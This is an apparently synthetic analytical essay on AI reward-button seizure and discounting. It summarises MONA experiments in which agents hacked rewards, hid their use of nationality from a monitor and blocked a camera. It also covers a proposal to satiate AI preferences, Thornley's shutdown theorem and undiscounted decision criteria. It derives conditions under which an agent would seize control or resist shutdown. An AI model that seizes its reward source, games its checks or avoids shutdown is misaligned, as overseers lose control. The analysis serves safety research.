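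Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what such an agent has a reason to control. In their diagram, arrows run from each action to the things it affects. The agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, chains lead through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, only the reward and approval for the current step count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the state its action directly affects, but nothing later. It therefore has no reason to use a step to prepare to seize a button, unless the preparation itself earns approval or reward. It still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

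They then compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. Each task allowed multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns high reward through two or more steps that work only together.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward for passing them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but not coverage. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted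 the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

The second task was to review loan applications. The model first wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality, then decided from that summary alone. In the invented data, the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 over five runs. The ordinary agent scored more by describing the same facts more negatively for English applicants, for whom the right answer was always rejection. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA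 agent's did not.

The third task is closest to seizing a button. On a small grid, an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that left the camera clear earned the reward only once. But the agent could push one box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent did what the researchers wanted, while with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could look further ahead without learning to block it. This fits the earlier formulas, in which a larger d protects against a more patient agent.

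The experiments also showed how the protection can fail. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a fixed copy of the model got when it finished the task. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned. The overseer has to base approval on whether a plan looks good, because approval based on outcomes brings back the incentives of a longer horizon.

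These demonstrations are small, with only two steps in the language-model tasks, and the researchers built each one to allow a multi-step hack. In a further environment, they expected ordinary training to make bidding agents collude and MONA to prevent it, but the agents never settled into collusion under either method. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring a better first defence. They also say it can't stop a one-step hack. An agent that already controls the button, like Ring and Orseau's agent with its delusion box, needs no foresight to use it.

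### When preparation costs nothing

The case for impatience usually assumes that an agent has to give up approval while it prepares to seize its reward. But an agent might prepare quietly and keep earning approval. Suppose that it receives p per step during the d steps of preparation, and that afterwards it either gets full reward forever, with probability q, or nothing. If neither source ever stops by itself, cooperation is still worth p/(1 − γ), but now

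seizing = p(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ) + qγᵈ/(1 − γ)

The first part is the approval earned during preparation. Subtracting cooperation from seizing gives

difference = γᵈ(q − p)/(1 − γ)

Both γᵈ and 1 − γ are positive for every γ between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on q − p. The agent seizes the button if its chance of success is higher than the approval it gets per step, however impatient it is. The discount factor affects only how much it gains by doing so.

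With the earlier values of p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and d = 100, the gain from seizing is:

| Discount factor | No approval during preparation | Full approval during preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.00 | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | −1.94 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 8.30 | 14.6 |
| 0.999 | 352 | 362 |

At γ = 0.95, the agent cooperates if preparing to seize the button means losing all human approval, and seizes the button if it loses none. Discounting deters this agent only because it must give up reward before it can seize the button.

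Even a small loss of approval during preparation can deter the agent from seizing the button. If preparation reduces approval by c per step, the agent seizes when c is less than (q − p)γᵈ/(1 − γᵈ). At γ = 0.95, this threshold is about 0.0024, which is 2.4 per cent of the approval the agent would otherwise receive. At γ = 0.9, losing about a hundredth of a per cent is enough to deter it, but at γ = 0.99, even losing all of it isn't. Defenders of impatience can fairly reply that preparation with no loss of approval is rare, since planning and concealment take time and computing power. But an agent that receives the same reward for adequate work as for excellent work may have plenty of both to spare.

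Unlike a steep discount, a strict cut-off gives later rewards no weight at all. An agent with γ = 0.5 gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰, which is still enough to decide between two plans that are otherwise equal. BoMAI gives no weight to reward after the current episode, and a MONA agent's training gives none to later steps. If taking control would bring more reward only after the cut-off, the agent is indifferent, so the slightest disadvantage before then makes it cooperate and the slightest advantage makes it take control. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained to look a limited number of steps ahead could still find a longer hack if the early steps happened to be well rewarded on their own. They think this is highly unlikely to produce the long plans that people should fear, because most such plans need deliberate search.

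### Satisfying the agent

Since the agent's choice depends only on q − p when preparation loses it no reward, people could also make cooperation more attractive by raising p. In 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposed something similar for AI systems that develop wishes their makers didn't intend. The essay compares such wishes to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, but people with enough food can be hungry several times a day without harming anybody. If an AI wants a high score, its developers can give it one at almost no cost.

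To find out how much to pay, the developers first offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 per cent chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, with some neutral outcome if it loses. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. They then pay that amount for every task unless they catch the AI undermining their control, with an optional bonus for good work. The 99 per cent figure is only an example, and a lower one would leave more room for the bonus to motivate the AI.

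If the best cheap outcome is worth 1 and the neutral outcome 0, the payment is worth 0.99. An AI that gives probability c to the developers keeping their promise values cooperation at 0.99c. Attempting a takeover, with probability q of getting the best outcome, is worth q. The AI therefore has a reason to attempt it only if

q > 0.99c

If the AI trusted the developers completely, it would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of success. If it thought they were only 50 per cent likely to keep their promise, a 49.5 per cent chance of success would be enough. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to keep their promises even during the experiments that measure the AI's preferences.

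This is the condition for free preparation with p = 0.99c, and it doesn't depend on γ. If the payments continued forever, they would satisfy a patient agent as well as an impatient one. But the payments might end, while a seized source would last. Suppose the AI trusts its developers completely for now but expects the arrangement to have a probability h = 0.001 of ending at each step. Suppose also that it can try to seize the source without giving up any reward beforehand, with an even chance of permanent success. At γ = 0.99, cooperation is worth 90 and seizing 50. At γ = 0.9999, cooperation is worth 900 and seizing 5,000. Impatience therefore still favours cooperation here, as it does when ordinary approval can end.

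The proposal is therefore safest for an AI that wants little and doesn't look far ahead. Its method of measurement assumes that developers can satisfy the AI's preferences one task at a time, as they could with a wish for reward on the current task. Under the proposal, a wish for lasting influence on the AI's deployed successors counts as hard to satisfy, as does a wish for reward as a means to long-term power.

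Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wishes could make its other wishes more important. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambition for power. Once the easy part is satisfied, the AI acts almost entirely on its ambition, although it still has a strong reason to avoid getting caught and losing its rewards. Bostrom's tokens would have a similar effect. After five tokens, only a ten-billionth of the AI's possible utility remains, so any other motive it had would easily outweigh the sixth token.

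An AI could also overestimate its chance of success, and it could lose interest in working hard once it had almost everything it wanted. Some people who commented on a draft could hardly imagine why the second problem would occur, while others thought it almost certain to ruin the scheme. It is also unclear whether developers can find out what an AI wants. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, generally denied having preferences of its own in two trials, though in one it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity. The model may have been right about itself, or it may have avoided admitting to wishes it expected people to dislike, and two conversations can't distinguish between these explanations.

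### Patience and usefulness

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the most general argument against relying on impatience. It proves one theorem about when an agent interferes with its off switch and another about what the agent would give up to influence whether anyone presses it. The switch stops the agent rather than rewarding it, but the choice has the same form as seizing a source of reward, since the agent can accept a loss now to affect what happens later.

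He calls an agent minimally patient if, in at least one situation, it would give up some success now for a large enough gain later, and would refuse some extra success now if that reduced its later success enough. Suppose that in such a situation the agent prefers staying on to being shut down before the later step. It also prefers making a sacrifice for the later gain to staying on without making one. If its preferences are consistent, it therefore prefers making the sacrifice and staying on to being shut down without making it. By similar reasoning, an agent that prefers shutdown would make a sacrifice to bring it about. An indifferent agent would make either sacrifice.

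In Thornley's example, the agent's goal is to discover facts. It would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and it is indifferent between being shut down at the second step and staying on for that step but discovering nothing. So the agent would give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 facts at the next step. If it discounts each step by a constant factor γ, this requires only that 101γ > 50, or γ > 0.495. An agent with a discount factor that low puts about half of its total weight on the first step, so few people would call it patient.

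Thornley argues that an agent without even this much patience would be nearly useless, because it would ignore everything after its next action. More patience generally makes an agent more useful, but also makes it willing to sacrifice more to influence the button. His theorem shows that the agent would accept certain sacrifices for a sufficient gain, but not that it will ever get the opportunity, since preventing a shutdown might in practice always require a larger sacrifice. For this reason he considers training impatient agents promising, and says the key question is whether people can keep the required sacrifice larger than the agent would accept. He has also explored agents that have no preference between some pairs of outcomes and aren't indifferent between them either, since the theorem doesn't cover them.

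One way to keep human approval the better option is to make the agent's horizon shorter than the fastest route to control. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step clearly smaller than the agent would need to have a dangerous effect. That step could be long for a weak agent but very short for a strongly superhuman one, and they say nobody can be sure how short. People would have to estimate d for an agent that may know more about its options than they do, and shorten the horizon each time its abilities improved.

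Defenders of short horizons can also deny that useful agents must be patient. BoMAI can work on one question per episode while people decide what to do with its answers, and MONA leaves long-term planning to an overseer. A mathematical result by Farquhar and colleagues supports this reply. If approval equals the future reward that a human expert would go on to collect after each action, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert and can earn more. They also prove that the agent acts optimally over the whole task if approval equals the highest future reward that anyone could obtain. But if that reward includes the proceeds of a seized button, the agent would seize the button even though it is impatient. The method's safety therefore depends on an overseer who refuses to approve such steps, and the need for approval limits the agent to plans whose merits the overseer can see. MONA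 would probably never have found the move by the program AlphaGo that baffled top Go players in 2016, because the people judging it took it for a mistake.

Impatience favours the button when honest work takes longer than seizing to earn a reward. Suppose that a supervisor gives a reward of 1 for each finished project, that a project takes 1,000 steps, and that seizing the button takes 100 steps without reward. At γ = 0.9999, the agent seizes if its chance of success is better than about one in 1,000. At γ = 0.99, a chance of about one in 840,000 is enough, because the first approval would come 900 steps after the first reward from the button, and an impatient agent hardly values a reward that late.

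*Reward button alignment* describes a job where this matters. The button's owner gives an AI $100,000 to invest and promises to press the button if the AI turns the money into $1 billion. The owner then waits a year before pressing, so that lawyers, accountants and the police have time to discover any wrongdoing. An agent that acts once a minute and has γ = 0.999 would value that press at less than 10⁻²²⁸ of an immediate one, so it would have practically no reason to do the work. An overseer could get the impatient agent to work by rewarding each promising step at once, as in MONA, but the agent would then already have its reward by the time anyone discovered any fraud.

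## The view that an undiscounted total settles nothing by itself

The plain sum of future reward gives an agent that doesn't discount no reason to prefer a button to a supervisor, even though such an agent might seem the most patient and so the surest to want the permanent source. A reward at every step and a reward at every tenth step both add up to infinity. Boutilier and colleagues point out that when total reward has no bound, any policy could be arbitrarily good or bad if the agent followed it for long enough.

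Accounting for probabilities doesn't rank seizing the button against cooperating either. An attempt to seize it that succeeds with probability q has an infinite expected total for every q above 0. A one-in-a-billion chance after a thousand years of preparation therefore has the same expected total as approval at every step from now on. People can't make cooperation more attractive by approving more often, because approval at nine steps in ten already adds up to infinity.

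An undiscounted total ranks any finite amount of reward below an infinite one, which matters if approval is certain to end and the button isn't. When both could go on forever, the agent needs a further rule to choose between them. Several such rules exist, and they nearly always give the same answer about the button, though they give different answers about other choices.

### Comparing running totals

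After any number of steps, every stream has a finite running total. The overtaking criterion prefers one stream to another if, from some step onward, the first stream's total is never behind the second's, and the reverse does not hold. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, credits the idea to the economists Atsumi and von Weizsäcker, who each published on it in 1965. The steady stream beats the tenth-step stream under this criterion, since it leads by 90 after 100 steps and by 900 after 1,000.

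For the button, let both streams be expected rewards. Cooperation has brought pT after T steps. Seizing has brought nothing during the d steps of preparation and q per step since, so its running total is q(T − d). If q is greater than p, seizing is ahead once

T > qd/(q − p)

With p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and d = 100, the totals are equal at step 125, and seizing leads from then on. If preparation took a million steps, seizing would lead after 1.25 million. Under the overtaking criterion, the agent seizes however long the preparation takes, because later rewards eventually make up for the delay. It also seizes when the improvement is tiny. With p = 0.5, q = 0.501 and d = 1,000, it does so even though it breaks even only after 501,000 steps.

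If q is smaller than or equal to p, cooperation stays ahead and the agent cooperates. When the two are equal, cooperation leads by pd forever.

An attempt can have the higher expected total and still be likely to fail. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.11, the criterion favours an attempt that leaves the agent with nothing for the rest of time in 89 cases out of 100, because the reward in the other 11 outweighs the failures on average.

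### The average and what it ignores

Average reward gives a simpler calculation. Cooperation averages p. Seizing averages q(T − d)/T after T steps, which approaches q as T grows, so d does not affect the limit. The agent seizes if q is greater than p and cooperates if q is smaller. If they are equal, the agent is indifferent, even if seizing loses it half a million presses that it never makes up.

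Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, calls average reward the most studied criterion for undiscounted problems of this kind and the easiest to criticise. The standard complaint is that it ignores improvements in any finite number of steps. For example, a million steps of full reward followed by zero reward forever has an average of 0, the same as receiving no reward at any step.

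An agent that would raise its average reward by seizing the button therefore has a reason to do so at some point, but no reason to start today. An attempt that begins in a million years has the same average, and only never starting is worse.

Adding up how far each reward lies above or below the average recovers differences that are lost in the average itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, judge policies by average reward. To define a state's relative value, they subtract the best average from each reward, take the discounted sum, and let γ approach 1. Two states that lead to the same average can then differ in relative value by a finite amount, such as the reward an agent gives up while it prepares.

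Their example is close to the choice between a button and a supervisor. An agent can reach a state with a large reward M, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can return. On the way back it passes through a state with a reward of -1, where it could remain forever. The people who set the task want it to keep returning to M. Suppose they mistakenly give the state on the way a reward of M/20 instead. If M is 20 and the agent can collect it only about once in a hundred steps, returning averages about 0.2 per step and staying put averages 1. An agent that maximises average reward therefore gives up the large occasional reward for the small permanent one and stays put forever, which is the worst thing it could do by the people's real standard. The permanent source here came from a mistake in the reward, not from the agent seizing anything.

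### What holds for every discount factor near 1

Another approach keeps discounting but doesn't fix a single discount factor γ. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every γ close enough to 1. Jonsson credits David Blackwell with proving that such a policy exists in a finite Markov decision problem. Such a problem has finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

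The discounted threshold for seizing, qγᵈ > p, becomes q > p as γ approaches 1, and an agent with q equal to p never meets it. Blackwell optimality therefore gives the same answer as the overtaking criterion, even when q equals p.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, γ = 0.99 is enough for 100 steps of preparation, but for a million steps 1 − γ has to be below about 0.0000016. No single discount factor makes an agent Blackwell optimal in every problem, since a long enough preparation makes any fixed γ too low.

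The rules can give different results when neither stream's total pulls away from the other's. Suppose an "odd" stream pays ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, while an "even" stream pays 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The running totals are ½, ½, 1½, 1½, 2½ for the odd stream and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 for the even stream. The odd stream is ahead by ½ after every odd step and behind by ½ after every even one. Because each stream keeps falling behind the other, the overtaking criterion neither ranks one above the other nor counts them as equally good.

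Such a pair can come from a very simple problem. In an example that Jonsson adapts from earlier work, the agent makes one choice and then moves back and forth between two states whatever it does. One option pays 2 immediately, then 0 and 2 in turn. The other pays c, then 2 and 0 in turn. The first option's lead in total reward alternates between 2 − c and −c, so for any c between 0 and 2 neither choice is best under the overtaking criterion. Under the average-reward criterion, the first option is acceptable however large c is, because the choice affects only the beginning of an endless stream.

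A rule called average overtaking gives an answer by averaging the lead itself. In Jonsson's example, the lead averages 1 − c, so the agent takes the first option if c is at most 1. For the odd and even streams, the lead alternates between ½ and −½ and averages 0, so the two streams are equally good under this rule.

Blackwell's approach is more discriminating. At a given γ, the discounted value of the odd stream exceeds that of the even one by

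½ − γ/(1 + γ) = (1 − γ)/(2(1 + γ))

This is about 0.026 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0025 at γ = 0.99. It is positive at every γ below 1, so the odd stream is better by Blackwell's standard, although the advantage approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Under 1-optimality, a slightly weaker rule based only on that limit, the two streams are equal.

| Rule | Seizing, q > p | Seizing, q = p | Odd or even stream | Reward of 1 now or at the next step |
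|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | equal |
| Overtaking | seize | cooperate | no ranking | equal |
| Average reward | seize | equal | equal | equal |
| Average overtaking | seize | cooperate | equal | equal |
| Every γ near 1 | seize | cooperate | odd | now |

The agreement on seizing when q > p is no accident. Jonsson lists five conditions that one might want from an undiscounted ranking:

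- Raising the reward at some steps, and lowering it at none, makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
- If cutting both streams off after n steps leaves one better for every large n, the full version of that stream is at least as good as the other.
- Moving both streams one step later and putting the same reward in front of each doesn't change how they rank.
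- Adding the same rewards to both streams doesn't change how they rank.

Any rule that meets all five conditions must rank a stream with a higher average above one with a lower average. An agent following such a rule therefore seizes the button when q is greater than p and cooperates when q is less than p. If the two are equal, cooperating yields more reward during the preparation for seizing and the same reward afterwards, so the condition about raising rewards favours cooperating. The five conditions therefore settle the basic choice about the button without discounting or any formula for the total.

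### Counting every gain and favouring no moment

Nobody can turn these conditions into a score that works for every stream. The difficulty first appeared in economics, where the steps are generations and the rewards are their well-being. Many economists thought it unfair to count later generations for less. Nakamura quotes Frank Ramsey, who called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and notes that discounting by 1 per cent per period leaves a reward with about 37 per cent of its weight after 100 periods.

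Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined how far various sets of conditions on preferences over an infinite future imply impatience. Nakamura describes the central result as follows. No ranking of all the streams can satisfy three demands together:

- It prefers a stream that is better for some generations and worse for none.
- It is indifferent to swapping the well-being of two generations.
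- It is continuous, meaning that very small changes in everyone's well-being can't overturn a clear preference.

In 2003, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that dropping the demand for continuity doesn't help if the ranking has to come from a score. No function that assigns each stream a real number can rise with every gain and also stay the same under every swap. One can prove this with streams that pay only 0 or 1:

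1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. For each real number s between 0 and 1, define a stream that pays 1 at step n if the nth fraction is below s, and 0 otherwise.
2. Add one extra reward to the stream for s, at a step where it paid 0. The score has to rise, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one.
3. Take a larger number s′. Its stream pays wherever the stream for s pays, and at infinitely many other steps. If it doesn't already pay at the step with the extra reward, swap that 0 with one of its additional 1s. The swap leaves its score unchanged, and it still pays more than the improved stream for s. Its score therefore lies above the whole gap for s.
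4. The gaps for different numbers never overlap, and each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. There are fewer, so no such score exists.

In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007), Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero extended the result by proving that no real-valued score preserves the overtaking criterion.

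The proof uses only sequences of numbers, so it also applies to the moments of one agent's life. The moral argument doesn't apply here, because an agent that prefers its reward early wrongs nobody. But the impossibility still holds for an agent that has no such preference and wants every reward it can get. If it compares plans by giving each a number, as most learning algorithms do, it must either ignore some gains or care when they come.

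Each way of weighing reward has a drawback. Discounting violates the indifference to swaps, and so does the comparison at every γ near 1. The overtaking criterion leaves some pairs unranked. Average reward ignores gains confined to a finite number of steps. Nakamura considers this last drawback the smallest. Instead of requiring that every gain count, he requires a preference only if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. Together with a few other conditions, this leads to ranking streams by their average wherever the average exists. For streams without an average, the acceptable rankings depend on which conditions one adopts.

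That sacrifice looks smaller for society than for an agent near a button. Permanent control brings a fixed gain at every step, while the weaker demand lets the agent ignore the gain from any period of honest work that ends.

Swapping two moments is also a mild form of rearrangement. An agent indifferent to rearranging infinitely many moments couldn't even prefer a supervisor who rewards it at nine steps in ten to one who rewards it at one step in ten. Both reward streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so reordering either one can produce the other.

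The impossibility result covers all possible streams, but an agent may never face the ones that cause it. Jonsson notes that when a problem has finitely many states and actions, average overtaking can compare any two policies that each always choose the same action in a given state. The expected rewards of such policies settle into a repeating pattern, unlike the streams in the proof. Jonsson also reports that nobody can explicitly define a ranking of all streams of 0s and 1s that counts every gain and ignores swaps, even if the ranking need not assign scores. The basic choice about the button avoids this problem because it involves only a few states.

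### The agent that keeps waiting

An agent that can rank every pair of plans may still have no best plan. In Hutter's example, an agent can wait and receive nothing, or act and receive a single reward. If it first acts at step k, the reward is (k − 1)/k, which is ½ at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100.

An agent that lives for m steps and adds up its rewards should wait until step m to act. The wait grows with m, so an immortal agent never acts, which is why Hutter writes that "immortal agents are lazy". It gets nothing, although it could have had almost 1.

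An attempt to seize a button can have the same form. Suppose the agent gets no reward while it prepares, and after k steps its attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 1/k. If it succeeds, it receives full reward forever, and otherwise it gets nothing. The average reward of the plan is 1 − 1/k, which rises with every extra step of preparation. The overtaking criterion also ranks longer waits higher, because waiting for step k + 1 instead of step k gives a higher expected total reward after k(k + 1) steps, which is 110 steps for k = 10 and about a million for k = 1,000. Both rules therefore always rank a longer wait higher, even though waiting forever is the worst plan available because the agent never gets any reward.

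Discounting gives this agent a reason to stop waiting. The value of seizing after k steps is

γᵏ(1 − 1/k)/(1 − γ)

Waiting one more step multiplies this by γk²/(k² − 1), which is greater than 1 when k² is less than 1/(1 − γ). The best wait is therefore about 1/√(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, waits of 10 and 11 steps tie for best, and at γ = 0.9999 the best wait is about 100 steps.

| Steps of waiting | Chance of success and average reward | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 |
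|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 49.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 81.4 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 81.4 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 36.2 |

At γ = 0.99, cooperation is worth 100p, so the agent seizes only if p is below about 0.81. If it maximises average reward instead, it seizes whenever the supervisor sometimes withholds approval, however rarely. At p = 0.9, waiting eleven steps before seizing already gives the agent a better than 0.9 chance of success, and waiting twelve improves that chance further.

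An undiscounted agent of this kind would threaten its supervisors less than a moderately patient one, as long as it kept waiting, but it would also do no work. If it could earn approval while it prepared, it would work for p per step, always intending to seize the button a little later, and would behave just like an agent that had never considered the button. By contrast, an agent with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5 would work for 15 steps and then try to seize the button.

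Relying on endless waiting as a safeguard would be risky. An agent that could foresee its own delay might choose a fixed number of steps and keep to it. Waiting 1,000 steps isn't the best plan, but it has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and waiting longer could add at most 0.1 percentage points.

Philosophers know this problem from other examples. In 1983, John Pollock described a bottle of wine that improves forever. An immortal owner who always prefers to drink it a little later will never drink it. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed a wider class of such cases in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more does no harm and tastes good,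 so she takes them all and loses Eden. She would do better if she could bind herself to a finite number in advance.

The owner of the wine and the agent at the button get into trouble through a series of delays, so they could avoid it by discounting. Discounting wouldn't help Eve, since she might choose all the pieces at the same moment. It therefore solves the problem of endless waiting, but not the more general problem of infinitely many decisions, each sensible on its own.

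### When the average and the discounted value agree

Average reward and discounting are closely related. If a stream has an average, its discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ approaches that average as γ approaches 1. Nakamura traces this result to the mathematician Georg Frobenius in 1880. For streams without an average, this scaled value stays within the range over which the running average swings as γ approaches 1. For the stream whose runs of reward and no reward keep doubling in length, the scaled value never settles, but it stays within about 0.003 of ½ as γ approaches 1.

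Hutter proved a theorem about a different limit, in which the discounting stays fixed and the agent gets older. At each step k, he takes the discounted value of all reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and considers its limit as k grows. If this limit and the average both exist, they are equal. This holds for every stream of rewards and every scheme of weights that never increase with time and have a finite sum, including constant discount factors and discounts that change with age.

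A seized button that gives a reward of 1 at every step has an average of 1 and a scaled discounted value of 1 from any step on. But the theorem requires both limits, and one can fail to exist in ordinary cases. In Hutter's simplest example, rewards alternate between 1 and 0, so the average is ½. The scaled discounted value is 1/(1 + γ) when a reward comes next and γ/(1 + γ) when it doesn't, so at γ = 0.9 it alternates between 0.53 and 0.47 forever. The value also keeps changing if a supervisor approves exactly every tenth piece of work. The average is then 0.1, but the value at γ = 0.9 is 0.15 just before an approval and 0.06 just after one.

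Hutter also considers a sequence with much larger swings: one step with reward, two without, three with, four without, and so on. The average is again ½, but under a constant discount factor the value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. This happens because, late in the agent's life, each run is much longer than its horizon, and rewards beyond that horizon hardly count.

The theorem compares two measures of the same reward stream, so it also doesn't determine which plan an agent chooses. With p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and d = 100, an agent with γ = 0.95 cooperates and gets an average of 0.1, while an average-maximiser seizes the button and expects 0.5. In the long run, each agent's discounted value may match its own average even though the two agents choose different plans.

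More recent research uses discounting to find policies with a high average reward. In *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, Hong and Tewari (2025) explain that the standard method of repeatedly improving estimates of each state's value can fail when the goal is an average. They instead solve a discounted problem with a carefully chosen γ. Their algorithm's total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the shortfall per step approaches zero. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states.

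The method relies on an inequality from earlier work:

|(1 − γ)V* − J*| ≤ (1 − γ) × span

V* is the highest discounted value from a given state, and J* is the highest average reward. The span is the largest difference in relative value between two states, or roughly how much an agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best. If the span is 200 and γ = 0.9999, then (1 − γ)V* is within 0.02 of J*.

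Hong and Tewari assume that the agent can always recover from a bad state, so the best average reward is the same wherever the agent starts. This assumption doesn't hold if an attempt to seize the reward source can fail permanently, because the best average reward is then 1 after success and 0 after failure. Hutter similarly observes that some losses in the real world, such as losing an arm, are irreversible.

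Suppose instead that people forgive a failed attempt and the agent can try again. With d = 100 and q = 0.5, it needs two attempts on average, so it goes about 200 steps without reward and then has full reward forever. The best average is 1 from every state, and the span is 200. The scaled value of repeated attempts is 0.22 at γ = 0.99, 0.83 at γ = 0.999 and 0.98 at γ = 0.9999. All three values satisfy the inequality.

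If failed attempts are forgiven and the undiscounted agent can try as often as it likes, it will eventually succeed for any q above 0, and its average reward will be 1. It therefore tries to seize the button even if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and its supervisor approves 99 pieces of work in 100. A q below p protects people only if a failed attempt makes the agent lose its later reward.

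### The reply that every real agent has a finite life

A practical reader may object that all these difficulties come from assuming the agent runs forever, which no machine does. If an agent runs for m steps, its total is finite, and it can rank any two plans by adding up their rewards. The odd and even streams pose no problem, since one of them is ahead when the agent stops. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the total can be finite even without a fixed lifespan, for example if the agent earns one reward for reaching a goal, is certain to reach it, and then stops.

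This reply removes the infinite sums but leaves most of the agent's behaviour unchanged. Over m steps, cooperation brings pm and seizing brings q(m − d). With p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and d = 100, seizing is better for every life longer than 125 steps, the same point at which it overtook cooperation before. For an agent with a finite life, we can read the overtaking criterion as a claim about what is best in every sufficiently long life.

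The agent still tends to wait, but less. An agent whose chance of success is 1 − 1/k after k steps of waiting does best over m steps if it waits about √m of them. In a life of a million steps, it waits 1,000 and can expect about 998,000 presses. Even if its supervisor approves nine pieces of work in ten, it seizes the button if it has more than 380 steps to live. Hutter's agent, which can collect only one reward, still waits until its very last step, and gets nothing if someone switches it off one step early.

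A finite life does not guarantee a finite expected total either. Suppose that the chance of surviving to step t is 1/t. The agent will certainly stop at some point, but its expected number of steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite. An agent might survive this way if it became better at protecting itself the longer it ran. Its expected total would again be infinite whether it earned a reward at every step or at every tenth.

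## The view that the discount factor in training is not the agent's own patience

The calculations so far treat γ as part of what the agent wants. But γ is usually a setting in the training program that affects which behaviours get reinforced. The trained agent may want something other than reward, and it may plan much further ahead than γ would suggest. If so, nobody can tell from the training code whether the agent would seize its button.

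### What the discount factor does in training

Many training programs let an agent act, record the rewards, and then make each action more or less likely in similar situations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that the basic method strengthens an action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of rewards from that step on. The training program calculates this sum afterwards, so the agent doesn't need to know the discount factor γ, or even that rewards exist. Rewards that arrive after the episode ends don't enter the sum, so they have no weight in training whatever γ is.

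Two agents can therefore do equally well in training and want different things. Suppose an agent works through ten-step episodes, gets one reward at the end of each, and can't affect any other episode. A narrow agent wants as much reward as possible in the current episode. A broad agent also wants reward in all later episodes, and gives each episode δ times the weight of the one before. During training the broad agent can't change its later rewards, so it behaves exactly as the narrow one does, whether δ is 0.5 or 0.999.

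The developers then deploy the agent on a computer where it can edit the program that scores its later episodes. The edit takes time and lowers the current reward by 0.2, but it raises the reward in every later episode from 0.7 to 1. The narrow agent refuses. The broad agent gains 0.3δ/(1 − δ) in later episodes, which is more than 0.2 whenever δ is above 0.4, so it makes the edit. Both agents come from the same training with the same γ, and δ did not affect any training reward.

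The opposite mistake is to call an agent impatient when it has only learned to be efficient. *GEM* (2025) describes a small language model that learned to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with feedback on whether the number was higher or lower. With a smaller γ, the model learned to finish in fewer turns, approaching the about 5.6 turns needed when halving the range each time. A very patient agent that disliked wasted guesses would also halve the range. The experiment shows that γ shapes behaviour, but not that the model came to value early reward.

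### Discounting in current practice

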